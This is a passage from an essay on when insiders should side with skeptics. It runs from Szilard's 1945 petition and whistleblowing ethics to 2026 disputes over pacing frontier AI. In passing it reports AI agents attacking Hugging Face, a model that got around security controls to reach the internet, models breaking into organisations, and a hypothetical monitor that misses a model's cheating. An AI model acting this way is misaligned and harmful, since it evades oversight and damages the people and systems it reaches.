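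Meanwhile Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which he asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Officials later drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published these documents, infers that the lists were for punishing signers, but the lists come with no order to punish anyone. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Some couldn't get security clearance, and others still objected to the work.

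Ralph Bard, the navy's under secretary, had more power than any of the scientists. He sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to use the bomb without warning. After leaving his post on 1 July, he got a meeting with Truman and argued that invading Japan would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it.

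The doubters had more success after the war. Szilard helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, and Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

### Reasons for staying quiet

Loyalty and confidentiality are real duties, and a leak in 1945 could have helped an enemy. These duties are good reasons for silence when the information would help someone do harm and the organisation is willing to hear the objection internally. But neither duty was a reason to refuse to sign Szilard's petition, because it was addressed to the commander-in-chief and disclosed nothing to outsiders.

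After the war, Szilard wanted to publish the petition, but the army classified it again. An officer wrote to him that Groves was presumably worried that readers would think there had been dissension on the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. A company should decide before any dispute which facts are confidential, such as model designs and security weaknesses, so that it can't later treat anything embarrassing as a secret.

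Someone may also stay quiet now to keep their influence for a more important moment. This makes sense if they can say what that moment will be, the decision will still be open then, and speaking now would reduce their influence. Several of Rotblat's colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. The test took place on 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima. Others meant to wait until the war was over.

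The argument for waiting is easy to overrate because several things have to go right. Suppose speaking today has a 5% chance of preventing some harm, and speaking at a better moment would have a 20% chance. If there is a 50% chance that the better moment will come while the lead still has influence, and a 40% chance that the lead will then speak, waiting has a 4% chance of preventing the harm (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4), slightly worse than speaking today. The 40% will probably shrink each time the lead puts off speaking.

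Oppenheimer kept his influence in 1945 and used it in 1949 to oppose a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead, and the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. His career is only a partial test of waiting to speak, because he probably didn't secretly believe in 1945 that the bomb should go unused. A lead who is waiting to speak should write down now which event will make them do it, such as a release without an independent test of the monitor, and give the note to someone who will hold them to it.

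The race argument is that someone less careful would build the system anyway. Rotblat joined the project for this reason. The argument is sound if a rival is close, the rival is less careful, and taking part makes the outcome safer and not just sooner. The fear of a close rival was reasonable in 1939 but mistaken by late 1944. Rotblat could tell when his reason no longer applied because he had joined for one narrow purpose. Many of his colleagues found new reasons to continue, such as saving American lives in the war against Japan.

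AI companies certainly have close rivals, so that part of the argument is stronger for them than it was for Los Alamos in 1944. It is harder to establish that the rivals are less careful, because employees of every company can believe this of the others and they can't all be right. The argument also justifies at most building the system, not keeping quiet about its dangers. Anyone who relies on it should decide in advance what would make them abandon it, such as an agreement among rivals to slow down, or their own company dropping the precautions that were supposed to make it more careful than its rivals.

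The case for deferring to leaders is that they know things a researcher doesn't. Teller wrote that it was an accident that scientists had worked out "this dreadful thing", and that this gave them no right to a voice in its use. Deferring is reasonable when the leaders do know more about the question and have received and considered the objection.

In 1945 the scientists and the government could each assume that the other had dealt with the question of using the bomb. Teller left the decision to others, while Arneson, in his memo, treated the scientists as already consulted through the four advisers. Yet Oppenheimer, one of the four, testified in 1954 that they had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer also told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure, though Oppenheimer himself had just advised the government to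 use the bomb. Someone who defers should defer to a named person who has agreed to answer, and only until a fixed date.

Without limits like these, people can use the four arguments to excuse almost anything, because they can always point to a secret to keep, a more important meeting next month, a worse competitor or somebody better informed.

### Reasons for siding openly

People are partly responsible for what they help to build. Franck and colleagues wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that the dangers of nuclear power had made this impossible. Similarly, a team lead who approves a model's test results is partly responsible for its release.

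Teller told Szilard that if the moral objections ever convinced him, he would quit instead of protesting, because no amount of protest "will save our souls". He had a point that a clear conscience is a poor aim for a protest. But sharing responsibility for a system is also a reason to prevent the harm it could do, and the people who built it often know best how. This reason for speaking out is weaker for someone who has contributed very little or feels only a vague unease.

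The public also has some claim to know about dangers that others are imposing on it. Szilard wrote in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that Americans didn't know about the choice their government faced, so the people working on the bomb were the only sample of the population who could form an opinion on it. Even Teller wanted to make the broad facts public as soon as the military situation allowed.

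This claim is strongest for the existence and size of a danger, and weakest for technical details that would help an attacker. Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that people may be justified in revealing state secrets if they show suitable restraint and if the public ought to know and deliberate about the information. An AI company lacks the authority of an elected government at war, so its secrets presumably deserve less protection, except where revealing them would help someone steal or misuse a model.

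A senior person can protect junior ones by joining them. Twenty of the 70 people who signed in Chicago had "junior" or "research assistant" in their job titles. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that such people had little protection, whereas Szilard was a world-class physicist with international standing. When a lead signs an objection, management can't easily attribute it to inexperience, and nobody can punish all the signers without punishing someone who is hard to replace.

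But subordinates may feel they have to sign too. Szilard asked the people who received his letter to give everyone in their groups a chance to sign, and some may have found it awkward to refuse their boss. A lead can avoid this by signing alone, or by letting staff send their objections to someone else.

Open support can also correct a false appearance of agreement, since managers may take silence for consensus. Experiments by Nemeth and Chiles suggest that one person's open doubt may also make it easier for others to resist the majority. Correcting a false appearance of agreement matters less if the person in charge already knows about the disagreement. The Interim Committee knew that scientists disagreed, although it may not have known how many opposed using the bomb without warning. The lead should also state the doubt at its real strength. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that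 a model is dangerous shouldn't sound certain just to support a colleague.

### De George and Davis on whistleblowing

Whistleblowing raises the most ethical questions when someone goes public through the media, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), and philosophers disagree about what could justify it.

The best-known account is by Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, who based it on preventing harm. An employee may go public if the first three of these conditions hold, and has a duty to do so if all five do:

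1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other internal channels, up to the board if possible.
4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

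Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objects that such a theory doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. They usually suffer heavily for speaking out, they often fail to prevent the harm, and some of them reveal wrongs when there is no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, for instance, testified about the Challenger launch after the astronauts had died.

Michael Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He argues that people must reveal what they have learned through their voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if they believe that it is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty doesn't depend on whether speaking out would work. Defenders of De George's approach reply that Davis misread both the theory and cases like the Challenger launch.

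Suppose an engineer tells her team lead that a monitor misses most of a model's cheating. The lead has read the transcripts and privately agrees. Next week the lead is due to sign a safety report that calls the monitor effective.

On De George's account, the engineer has now met the second condition, and the third depends on the lead, who is her immediate superior. If the lead sympathises but does nothing, the internal procedure is failing because of the lead. Neither of them may go public yet, because the lead hasn't raised the problem with anyone. The lead's job is to take the transcripts to someone who can fix the monitor or stop the release. If everyone up to the board refuses to act, going public becomes permissible, provided the likely harm is serious enough. It becomes a duty only if the documents are convincing and publicity is likely to help.

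On Davis's account, the lead's signature matters most. If the report is misleading and the lead knows it, signing would contribute to the wrong, even if another manager would have signed instead. Refusing to sign may not be enough, because the lead's earlier work on the model could still contribute to it. But if the company corrects the report, admits that the monitor is weak and accepts the risk, it may be making a mistake without doing anything seriously wrong, and Davis's theory would not require the lead to go public.

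The theories differ more clearly about other employees. An accountant who comes across the transcripts by accident isn't complicit and so has no duty on Davis's view, but could have one on De George's. An engineer who is sure that nobody will listen has no duty to go public on De George's view, but may well have one on Davis's. Both theories imply that next week the lead should refuse to sign the report as written and take the problem higher.

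Both theories mostly treat the whistleblower as one person judging one situation, but several employees may be considering the same disclosure at once.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when several well-meaning people could each take an important step alone, and each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

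Suppose ten employees have the same alarming document, and publishing it would be a mistake because it would help attackers. If each employee decides independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 40%. With twenty employees, it would be about 64%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more than anyone else did, and so may have paid too much. Likewise, the employee who publishes is likely to be the one who most overestimated the benefits.

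Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone, and discuss three ways to apply it. People can talk to others in the same position and decide together. If they can't do that, they can allow for the likelihood that they are the outlier. They can also defer to a group or institution with the authority to decide.

The obvious reply is that conformity leads to the opposite error, in which nobody reveals a danger that the public needs to know about. Suppose the danger is real and publishing would help, but fear and doubt leave each of the ten employees only 20% likely to be willing. The results then depend on how many of them must agree before anyone publishes:

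| Employees who must agree | Chance of publishing when it would be a mistake | Chance of publishing when it would help |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 89% |
| Two | 9% | 62% |
| Six | Almost 0% | 0.6% |

Requiring a majority prevents nearly all the mistaken disclosures and nearly all the useful ones. Requiring a second person cuts the mistakes by more than three-quarters and keeps over two-thirds of the useful disclosures. The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The percentages are invented, apart from the standard example of ten people at 5%, and they assume that the employees judge independently.

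*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending people who act alone, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a fair point against a general rule of conformity, but history is a biased sample because people remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right.

The unilateralist's curse applies to steps that one person can complete. Szilard couldn't stop the bomb by himself, and if Truman had read his petition, he could still have ignored it. An internal objection therefore carries little of this risk, while publishing a document carries more because nobody can take it back.

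The curse can apply to companies too. If ten developers could each release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably release it first. So when a manager tells a doubter to respect the group's judgment, the doubter can fairly ask which group the manager means, since people outside the company have had no say.

### Which steps to take first

If someone who shares a skeptic's doubts may be wrong, they should usually begin with the steps that are easiest to undo:

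1. **Private support.** The lead tells the skeptic which parts of the claim they agree with. Before that, they should look at the evidence themselves, because sympathy without having read the logs could give the skeptic false confidence. The lead can withdraw this support in a sentence. But it has no effect on the project, so the two of them should agree on a date for doing more.
2. **A signed internal objection.** Before writing one, the lead should talk to the person who will decide and ask what they know that might answer the worry. The objection should go directly to that person, with a request for a reply by a certain date. Szilard's petition took 13 days to travel from Compton to Stimson's office and went no further. The lead can withdraw an objection if new evidence answers it, though colleagues will remember who signed.
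3. **Refusal of a task.** The lead should first object to the task, offer to do other work, and give enough notice for the company to respond. A narrow refusal, such as declining to sign an inaccurate report, is easier to defend and reverse than a refusal to work on the model at all. The lead should also ask who will do the task instead, in case the replacement knows less about the danger.
4. **Public agreement.** This means saying publicly that one shares the concern without revealing anything confidential, as some Anthropic employees did after Jacob Coxon's warning. The lead should first appeal internally, check the company's rules on public statements, and ask a colleague who disagrees to look for errors in the wording. A correction later on won't reach everyone who saw the original statement.
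5. **Resignation.** Before resigning, the lead should ask whether a transfer would be enough, what they could still achieve by staying, and who would take over any safety work. Exit ends most of a person's voice inside the company. If they mean the resignation as a warning, they also need to be free to explain it. Rotblat wasn't, so his colleagues learned nothing from it.
6. **Disclosure of confidential facts.** The lead should first try the internal channels and then a regulator or another authority that can act without making the facts public. They should get legal advice, because the law protects only some disclosures to some recipients. They should also ask at least one informed person who is willing to say no. If they still decide to disclose, they should leave out whatever would help an attacker. Nobody can undo this step.

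The order is a default, and people needn't take every step. A confidential report to a regulator may be wiser than resigning, and it leaves the lead in a position to see what happens next. An emergency can also justify skipping steps, such as when a company plans to release a dangerous model tomorrow and the board won't meet until next week. But the lead should be able to name the event and the date that make it an emergency, since almost everyone who wants to skip a step feels that time is short.

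## What has followed when insiders and leaders took the skeptics' side?

Nobody with authority over the atomic bomb took up Szilard's petition. Skeptics in four later disputes at technology companies had stronger allies, including chief executives and most of one company's board, so these disputes are a better test of what siding with skeptics can achieve.

### Google and Project Maven

Google agreed in 2017 to help the Pentagon use AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues in an email that September not to mention AI when they announced the contract, because military AI was such a sensitive subject. Her advice was about how to present the contract rather than whether to sign it, but after the New York Times published the email, she said that working on weapons was against her principles.

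Google employees learned of Project Maven in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

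This concession cost Google little at first. According to internal emails that reporters obtained, the contract was worth $15 million initially and perhaps $250 million per year later on, which was less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 revenue. The principles cost Google more that October, when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications.

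Employees who wanted no part in Maven got what they asked for, but those who wanted nobody to do the work did not, because the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to help make lethal autonomous weapons. Google's employees had no way to enforce the company's promise and had probably lost bargaining power since 2018. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

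### Sam Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Their statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only previous director to stay on the new board.

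Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive that weekend, said at the time that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, though many people thought the dispute was about that. OpenAI later had the law firm WilmerHale review the events, and the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI hasn't published the full report.

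Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits that account. Before the dismissal, he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

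But doubts about candour and doubts about safety did overlap. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well they were working. The journalist Keach Hagey gives an example in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by a joint safety board with Microsoft. When she checked, OpenAI's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that idea. Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. On this evidence, the directors thought they could no longer rely on Altman to tell them if a model was dangerous, though they didn't think any particular model was.

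The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but hardly anyone else understood why they had done it. They gave employees no examples. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation. Some of them might have hesitated if they had seen the memo.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a short statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone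 to slow down yet.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening with 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and the list kept growing. Mowshowitz relays an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

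The letter was only partly a case of staff dissent, because company leaders also backed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

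The companies could easily agree, because the letter was addressed to the government and required nothing of them. The mild wording probably also brought in many signatures. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it was still "softpedaling". Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people. Both may be right. A mild letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support slowing down now.

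### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic in September. He had researched pre-training, the first stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

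Sources disagree about the date of the post. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates it to Monday, 7 September. The Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* date it to Tuesday, 8 September. The later date is very probably right. X encodes the time of posting in each post's number, and the number of a colleague's reply to Coxon corresponds to about 6:30 p.m. on 8 September in San Francisco.

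That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work. He agreed with Coxon that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees rose with seniority. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

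Neither of them fully sided with Coxon. Hubinger shared his fear but not his verdict on Anthropic, writing that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. Even so, their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The writer Jasmine Sun suggests in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that they spread so far because the public was already angry about data centres and the Hugging Face attack had made the danger seem real.

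The four disputes compare as follows:

| | Who sided with the skeptics | Their power | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | About 4,000 employees, and then Google's leaders | Employees could leave; leaders controlled the contract | Google left Maven and renounced weapons work | The weapons pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Altman's removal | Four directors, one of whom changed sides | A legal majority, but little support from staff or investors | OpenAI lost its chief executive, then most of its board | Five days |
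| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,300 employees, including executives | Some could slow their own companies, but they petitioned the government | OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed preparing for a slowdown | Both still held this position in late November |
| Coxon's resignation | Hubinger and Marks | Standing as team leads, but no control over the company's course | The warning reached a mass audience | Too early to tell |

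The OpenAI directors had the most formal power over their company, but their result lasted the shortest time. Google's employees had no formal power, but they could make it harder for Google to hire and keep researchers, and their result lasted longer than many of them stayed at the company. Four well-known cases can't show how often siding with skeptics works, but they suggest that people who do so need support from those who will have to live with the decision.

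### What the leaders promised and what they did

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

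OpenAI's most specific proposal came from Pachocki on 22 November. He called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor models to a defined standard. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 37% chance would score 0.99, and one that always gave it a 45% chance would score 0.80.

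According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. But Microsoft's AI chief objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable. The score depends on the text a company tests and how its model divides that text into tokens, so companies would need a common test before they could agree on a limit. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

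On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

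By early December, some of these steps were further along than others:

| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to training its most powerful models | Carried out in September, after a model got around security controls to reach the internet |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Partly carried out, with limits on what the evaluators can see or publish |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Under way, and Amodei says he will extend it if safety progress is too slow |
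| Moving Anthropic's technical staff to safety and security | Dozens had moved, and more than 100 others were moving |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised as an experiment |
| Pachocki's common limits | Proposed, with no agreement |
| Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence | Proposed |

The staff figures come from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, which also reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These are the company's own claims. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access for evaluators hasn't entirely "survived contact with reality".

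The delay matters, but it is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Even at 1.3 times, Anthropic would make about 60 weeks' progress in the year. The real delay covers only pre-training, so other work on its models can continue.

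### Did dissent cause these steps?

Other pressures were growing at the same time, so the timing alone does not show that the skeptics brought about these decisions. Security incidents are the strongest rival explanation. OpenAI stopped training in September because of one. Amodei gave two reasons for his first essay, the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors, and did not list staff dissent as a reason. He said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's later delay, but the company's own models had broken into real organisations that year, which may have persuaded him to raise its standards.

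Regulation also came before much of the dissent. According to Fortune (2026), by the time of the July letter Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. On 4 September, four days before Coxon's post, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that called on frontier companies to agree on a framework for pacing. Executives who expect legislation have reason to propose their own version early.

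The share offerings are harder to assess. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for a marketing ploy. But Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its offering had raised $81 billion, too late to attract those investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors didn't mind the delay much, though one day's rise doesn't show that they liked it.

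Leaders may also have influenced staff. Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was public by 10 June, that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could respond. OpenAI had helped word the July letter. Some employees may have signed because their leaders had already made the concern respectable.

Coxon's post probably affected the timing of Amodei's September essay more than its content. Four days is a short time to devise an international plan and commit a company to part of it. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Comparing the two companies suggests that dissent played some part, since Anthropic had about three times OpenAI's share of signatories and delayed training without a specific incident. But Anthropic's leaders and staff may both have been more worried to begin with, and two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

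The incidents were probably the main cause of the decision to delay training, with the skeptics making it harder for leaders to treat the incidents as isolated mistakes. Dated internal messages about that decision would be better evidence than the order of public announcements.

### Wiblin's case for pressure, and the dispute over a bill

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that pressure on AI companies, including staff objections, public resignations and investigative journalism, has achieved a lot for modest effort. He says that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear that staff who come to see them as the bad guys will leave and be hard to replace. He also thinks this pressure can work faster than legislation.

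Amodei describes a similar mechanism from the employer's side. In his second essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company, but OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days. OpenAI's retreat from its exit agreements in 2024 also fits Wiblin's argument.

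Wiblin is campaigning for more pressure, so he has reason to emphasise the successes. Even if his argument is right, staff may not press for caution. At OpenAI in 2023, staff threatened to resign en masse, which defeated the directors who were trying to oversee the company and restored the chief executive those directors distrusted.

Some employees also doubt that their executives are listening. In November, Mills's sources complained that executives had lost touch with the risks, two months after Marks wrote that concern rose with seniority. Marcus gathers that the debates reach the highest levels of the companies. These accounts could all be true if senior researchers are worried but the people above them aren't, or if executives worry about future models but know little about the current ones. Either way, agreement in a public essay doesn't ensure that a warning about a particular model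 will reach someone who acts on it.

Anthropic's draft federal AI bill is the best evidence against relying on leaders' public agreement. The draft leaked while the company was privately circulating it in Washington. By Wiblin's account, the government could have stopped a dangerous training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court. The government would have had to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

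The draft would also have overridden much of the AI safety law in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause seemed intended to stop states from halting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though as written it had no legal effect. This looked odd coming from a company whose chief executive put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to limit federal power. Wiblin accepts that parts of the Trump administration were extremely hostile to the company and might have used broad discretion to extract political concessions. But he argues that Anthropic could have let states keep the power to stop a model, or let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. Either option would guard against a hostile federal government without making one official responsible for every emergency.

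After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state law, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. On 30 November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also proposed letting regulators block training runs that posed unacceptable risks. These positions are much closer to Wiblin's, although "most areas" may not include the power to stop a model.

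The dispute therefore supports both sides. Anthropic changed its position under pressure, as Wiblin would predict. But the public pressure began only after a leak, and much of it came from outsiders. Most employees hadn't seen the bill, so they couldn't have objected to it, and some had just watched their chief executive publicly agree with the skeptics.

### Agreeing with the skeptics and building anyway

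Leaders who endorse a warning and keep building give critics a standard to judge them by. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of its draft bill, he listed actions the company had taken, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of Claude to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied with his own list, which included support for California's SB 53, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both lists seem largely accurate, and people who already distrust Anthropic will probably give more weight to Calvin's.

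OpenAI has the same problem. In September it told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after it endorsed the letter. This broke no promise, since the letter hadn't asked companies to stop, but it shows how little the endorsement committed OpenAI to.

Siding with skeptics can also make enemies among people who want faster progress. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, recounts that President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay. The article also describes the charge of regulatory capture, that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. If a model causes harm, the victims' lawyers can also cite the chief executive's estimate of the danger as evidence in court and ask why the precautions weren't stronger.

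People like Hubinger and Marks take a different risk. If they repeat the warning and the company's plans don't change, colleagues may come to treat them as George Ball's colleagues treated him. Anthropic can point to their candour as a sign of a healthy culture, and to some extent it is one. But however freely they can post about their teams' findings, their influence depends on whether those findings can delay a model.

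The greatest risk is that leaders who recognize the danger are wrong to think they can manage it. In his November essay Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might overtake the United States. He also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds that belief, or why he expects to find out in time if it is false. The essay doesn't name a test result that would make Anthropic stop, so employees can't tell how close the company is to stopping.
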